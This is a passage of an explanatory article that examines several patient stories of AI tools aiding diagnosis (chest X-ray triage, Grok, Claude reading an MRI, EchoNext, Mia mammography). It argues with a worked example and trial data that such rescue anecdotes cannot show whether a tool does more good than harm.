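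If Covey's all clear was also a preliminary check, nobody had written the formal report yet, so the AI did not overrule a radiologist. In *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, an article for the Society of Radiographers, Will Phillips notes that the staff who take X-rays have less training in interpreting them. They are unlikely to spot the earliest signs of a stage 1 cancer.

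The benefit to Covey depends on what would have happened without the AI. If the reporting radiographer would have noticed the shadow anyway, the AI may have saved only the wait for a report, which a manager at the hospital said could be about eight days. Mark Phillips's account implies a delay of at least six weeks. Covey said she was told that the cancer would not have been visible to a radiographer for another six months, which is hard to reconcile with Phillips's description of a subtle shadow.

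The interview compares five-year survival of about 65 percent for stage 1 lung cancer with 5 percent for stage 4. That difference would measure Covey's benefit only if doctors would otherwise have found her cancer at stage 4, and none of the accounts gives evidence of that.

LungIMPACT, which used a different program, offers a rough guide from similar patients. Lung cancer patients whose X-rays only the AI had classed as abnormal waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. Covey could therefore have faced a delay of months, but her case can't show that she would have.

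### A chatbot that sent a man back to hospital

The Grok story began with a Reddit post on 4 December 2025, according to Upworthy (2026). A 49-year-old man had gone to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. IBTimes UK's *How Grok Saved A Man's Life When Doctors Couldn't* reports that the doctor found his abdomen soft, diagnosed acid reflux and sent him home with an acid-blocking drug. Still in severe pain, he typed his symptoms into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

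Grok's answer listed a perforated ulcer and atypical appendicitis as possible causes and advised him to return and ask for a CT scan. He went back and insisted on a scan, which showed a badly inflamed appendix close to bursting. Surgeons removed it.

Grok helped by advising the man to go back. It did not read a scan or settle on a diagnosis. Sending everyone with severe abdominal pain for a CT would also have been right for this man, but many others would have had scans they did not need.

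Even without Grok, the man might have returned as the pain continued, though perhaps after his appendix had burst. The account comes from the patient, and IBTimes UK quotes nobody who treated him. Musk, who has encouraged people to upload X-rays and MRI scans to Grok, cited the case as proof of what AI can do in medicine. The case is no evidence that Grok can read those scans, and according to the same article, Grok has misread medical images.

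### A shoulder MRI without a final answer

Claude did have the images in Finkelstein's case. Finkelstein, a software developer, had an MRI after a few weeks of pain in his right shoulder, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Reviewed An MRI And Challenged A Doctor's Diagnosis*. The radiologist reported a partial tear of the subscapularis, one of the four rotator cuff tendons that stabilise the shoulder. The clinic proposed starting an aggressive treatment plan the same day.

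Finkelstein gave Claude Opus 4.8 several hundred image files and a one-line description of his pain. He used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, so it could open and process the files. After about an hour, the model reported that the tendon looked intact.

Finkelstein then gave the model the radiologist's report and asked it to settle the disagreement. It again found no tear, only mild wear where the tendon joins the bone, and expressed moderate to high confidence. This second opinion wasn't independent, because the model was assessing its own earlier answer and Finkelstein had also given it notes from conversations in which another chatbot, GPT 5.5 Pro, had questioned the clinic's treatment plan. The tool split the work among several copies of Claude, which may reduce the influence of earlier answers but can't replace a fresh reading by someone else.

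HotHardware does not mention a third reading by another radiologist or a surgical inspection of the tendon. Finkelstein, who first told the story on his blog, accepts that the clinic and the model could both be wrong.

Knowing whether he had a tear would not settle how to treat him. According to Baptist Health, a US hospital group, nearly everyone over 40 has some rotator cuff damage on MRI, so a tear may be unrelated to a patient's pain. The clinic had also proposed shockwave therapy and a homeopathic injection. GPT 5.5 Pro's objections to these treatments could be right even if the radiologist was right about the tear.

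Without Claude, the patient would probably have accepted the clinic's treatment or sought a second opinion from a human clinician. Without a confirmed diagnosis, it is unclear whether Claude helped him avoid an unnecessary treatment or led him to forgo a useful one.

### A failing heart behind an asthma diagnosis

In the best documented of the five cases, AI did not read any scans. Quiros, a 45-year-old caregiver and security guard, went to a New York emergency department in February 2025 after four days of coughing and worsening breathlessness. His chest X-ray looked normal. The doctors learned that he had recently breathed wildfire smoke, treated him for asthma and sent him home.

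They had also recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. As part of a trial, a program called EchoNext analysed it and rated Quiros at high risk of structural heart disease, meaning damage to the heart's muscle or valves. A week later he had a heart ultrasound. The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem*, a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that his heart was pumping out only 10 percent of its blood with each beat. A healthy heart pumps out more than half.

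Genetic tests then revealed a rare disorder associated with sudden death. His condition worsened despite medication, and he received a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*.

EchoNext's developers published the case in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led them, founded Pathway Labs to market the program, and NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system that treated Quiros, helped fund the company. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Pathway Labs promoted the case as the first heart transplant attributable to AI-based disease detection.

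Quiros almost certainly needed urgent treatment, but it is less clear that he needed AI to get it. Roxana Mehran, a cardiologist at another New York hospital and president of the American College of Cardiology, said that his ECG was abnormal and that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for an ultrasound. Elias points out that many ECGs are abnormal, and that giving all those patients an ultrasound would be unaffordable. Quiros's heart was so weak that he would probably have returned to hospital before long, but he could have died first. AI may therefore well have saved his life by correcting an error that a less hurried doctor might not have made.

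### Cases in which the AI was wrong

Researchers have also documented cases in which the AI was wrong, although they rarely name the patients. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 20 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the software missed 13 cancers that radiologists had flagged. A hospital could truthfully publish each case as a story about a radiologist finding a cancer that AI had missed.

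AI can also mislead physicians. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, four of five readers accepted a chatbot's wrong cancer diagnosis. The experiment used stored scans, but the same error in a clinic could lead to the wrong treatment.

Studies can look for errors in both directions. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), describe an eight-month test of Mia, the software that flagged Cook's mammogram, at a Birmingham screening service. Mia ran in the background while two human readers assessed each mammogram. The researchers reviewed its disagreements with the readers and examined both the cancers it flagged and those it did not flag.

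Patients can rarely do this for themselves. In GEMINI, a clinician told each recalled woman that AI had detected an area that needed more tests, so Cook knew what had led to her diagnosis. But if a radiologist glances at a "normal" tag and misses a cancer she would otherwise have found, the patient gets a clear result. If the cancer causes symptoms two years later, neither the patient nor her doctor can easily tell whether the tag contributed to the miss. So even if nobody tries to hide failures, more rescues than failures will become news.

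### How a harmful tool can produce 50 true stories

Suppose two hospitals each use an AI tool on 100,000 scans. A rescue is a cancer that radiologists find only because of the AI. A new miss is a cancer that they overlook with the AI but would have found without it.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rescues | 50 | 50 |
| New misses | 5 | 60 |
| Net change in cancers found | +45 | −10 |

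Each hospital can publish 50 true stories in which AI found a patient's cancer. Both tools produce such stories at the same rate, so reading all 100 shouldn't change someone's estimate of which hospital has the tool that helps. More stories won't change it either, unless the reader also learns about the cancers each tool missed.

In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI flagged 10 cancers that the radiologists missed, but it missed 13 that they found. The women with those 10 cancers had good reason to be grateful for the software, even though it would have found three fewer cancers on its own than the radiologists did.

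The table also gives every cancer equal weight. If some of the 50 rescues are overdiagnoses, even Tool A helps fewer patients than its total indicates. The table also leaves out false alarms, which could add thousands of unnecessary tests.

Measuring the net effect takes far more data than collecting stories of rescues. Suppose radiologists would find 500 cancers in 100,000 scans without AI, and therefore 545 with Tool A. A randomised trial nearly twice the size of MASAI, with 100,000 people in each group, could easily fail to confirm this gain, because even if the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 45 or more cancers between the groups about one time in six.

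#### More scans, more stories

Mark Phillips argues that Covey's case is important because "it is not exceptional". More than 150 NHS hospitals use Harrison.ai's tools, so there are probably many similar cases. But a widely used tool will produce many rescues even if it does more harm than good. The Royal Surrey takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year. If 150 hospitals of that size used the imaginary Tool B, it would produce 3,000 rescues and 3,600 new misses a year.

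Patients like Covey can't show which of the two tools Harrison.ai's product resembles, and the comparison doesn't suggest that it is like Tool B. Mark Phillips also points out that hospitals kept paying for the software after central funding ended, and calls this the strongest sign of its clinical value. Their decision suggests that staff find it useful, but a hospital might pay for faster reports or an easier working day without knowing whether patients live longer.

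Sources sometimes give the number of scans behind a story. Elias says his team analyses nearly 500,000 ECGs a year. NewYork-Presbyterian also describes a test of EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound. The program rated about 9 percent of them as high risk, and about half of those later had an ultrasound. Nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease, so very roughly 2,800 people had the disease and 1,000 did not.

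This result is much better evidence for EchoNext than one transplant. The hospital says it was about double the share of scans that find disease after an ordinary referral. But about half of the high-risk patients did not have the ultrasound, and the figures don't show how many of the patients rated low risk were also ill. The SAGE trial, which included Quiros, is testing whether the program helps emergency departments detect and manage heart disease better.

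In PRAIM, a breast screening study, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted an AI alert, and each could have had a story like Cook's. Eisemann and colleagues also counted the alerts that radiologists rejected, so their study can show how often an alert leads to a cancer diagnosis.

#### A fast diagnosis and a trial that found no difference

A patient's account of her care can't show what would have happened without the AI. For example, the University of Glasgow's *Patient hails ‘incredible’ use of AI to speed up detection* reports that a woman in Glasgow named Diane had a chest X-ray at about 3.30 one afternoon and, by 9.15 the next morning, had a phone call referring her for a CT scan. Qure.ai, which makes the AI used, qXR, also told her story in *Saving Lives with AI* (2025).

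In LungIMPACT, the same program led to earlier reports but did not measurably speed up lung cancer diagnoses. Diane's quick phone call is consistent with that result. The Glasgow hospital may have had open CT appointments, or her care may have moved quickly even without the program. We can't tell which from her story alone.

The people who tell such stories often have something to gain. Companies want customers, hospitals want to show they spent money well, and researchers want attention for their results. Greater Manchester Cancer, a regional NHS cancer alliance, published a similar account of a patient called Linda that included a radiologist's praise for AI-assisted X-rays. These incentives don't make the stories false, but they affect which patients the public hears about and encourage tellers to describe an earlier diagnosis as a saved life.

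### What Cook's case can establish

A single confirmed case can show that something is possible. Cook's case shows that double reading can miss a cancer and that software can prompt other readers to find it. It also gives researchers a reason to study how often this happens and what readers do with the software's other flags.

Cook was one of 11 women in the GEMINI study whose cancers were found through the extra review of AI flags. Another 44 women were recalled after the same review and did not have cancer. The live review that found Cook's cancer increased recalls. The reduction in unnecessary recalls that she mentions as a benefit of AI came from simulations of ways to use it.

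The study also shows how easily Cook's cancer could have gone undetected. Because of a computer coding error, images from 4,992 women never reached the AI. If it would have found extra cancers among them at the same rate, roughly one per 1,000 women, four or five of them had a cancer that the extra review would have caught. Nobody can identify these women, who would have received the same clear result that Cook would have had without AI.

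Her case also doesn't guarantee that the software will work as well after the hospital updates its equipment. An earlier evaluation found that Mia was vulnerable to changes in the software of mammography machines, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Say Aye to AI*. De Vries and colleagues therefore paused such changes during GEMINI. The developer had recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but the team lacked the time and approvals. Mia flagged slightly more women than in the earlier evaluation (14.6 against 13 percent). A hospital that wants to repeat Cook's result would need to check the AI whenever its mammography machines change.

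The largest gap in the evidence is how many women had cancer that the AI and the readers both missed, or that the AI flagged but the senior readers dismissed. De Vries and colleagues plan to track cancers that appear between screenings in the same group of women. This will show how many patients the AI and readers together missed, but the study will still lack a randomised group screened without AI for comparison.
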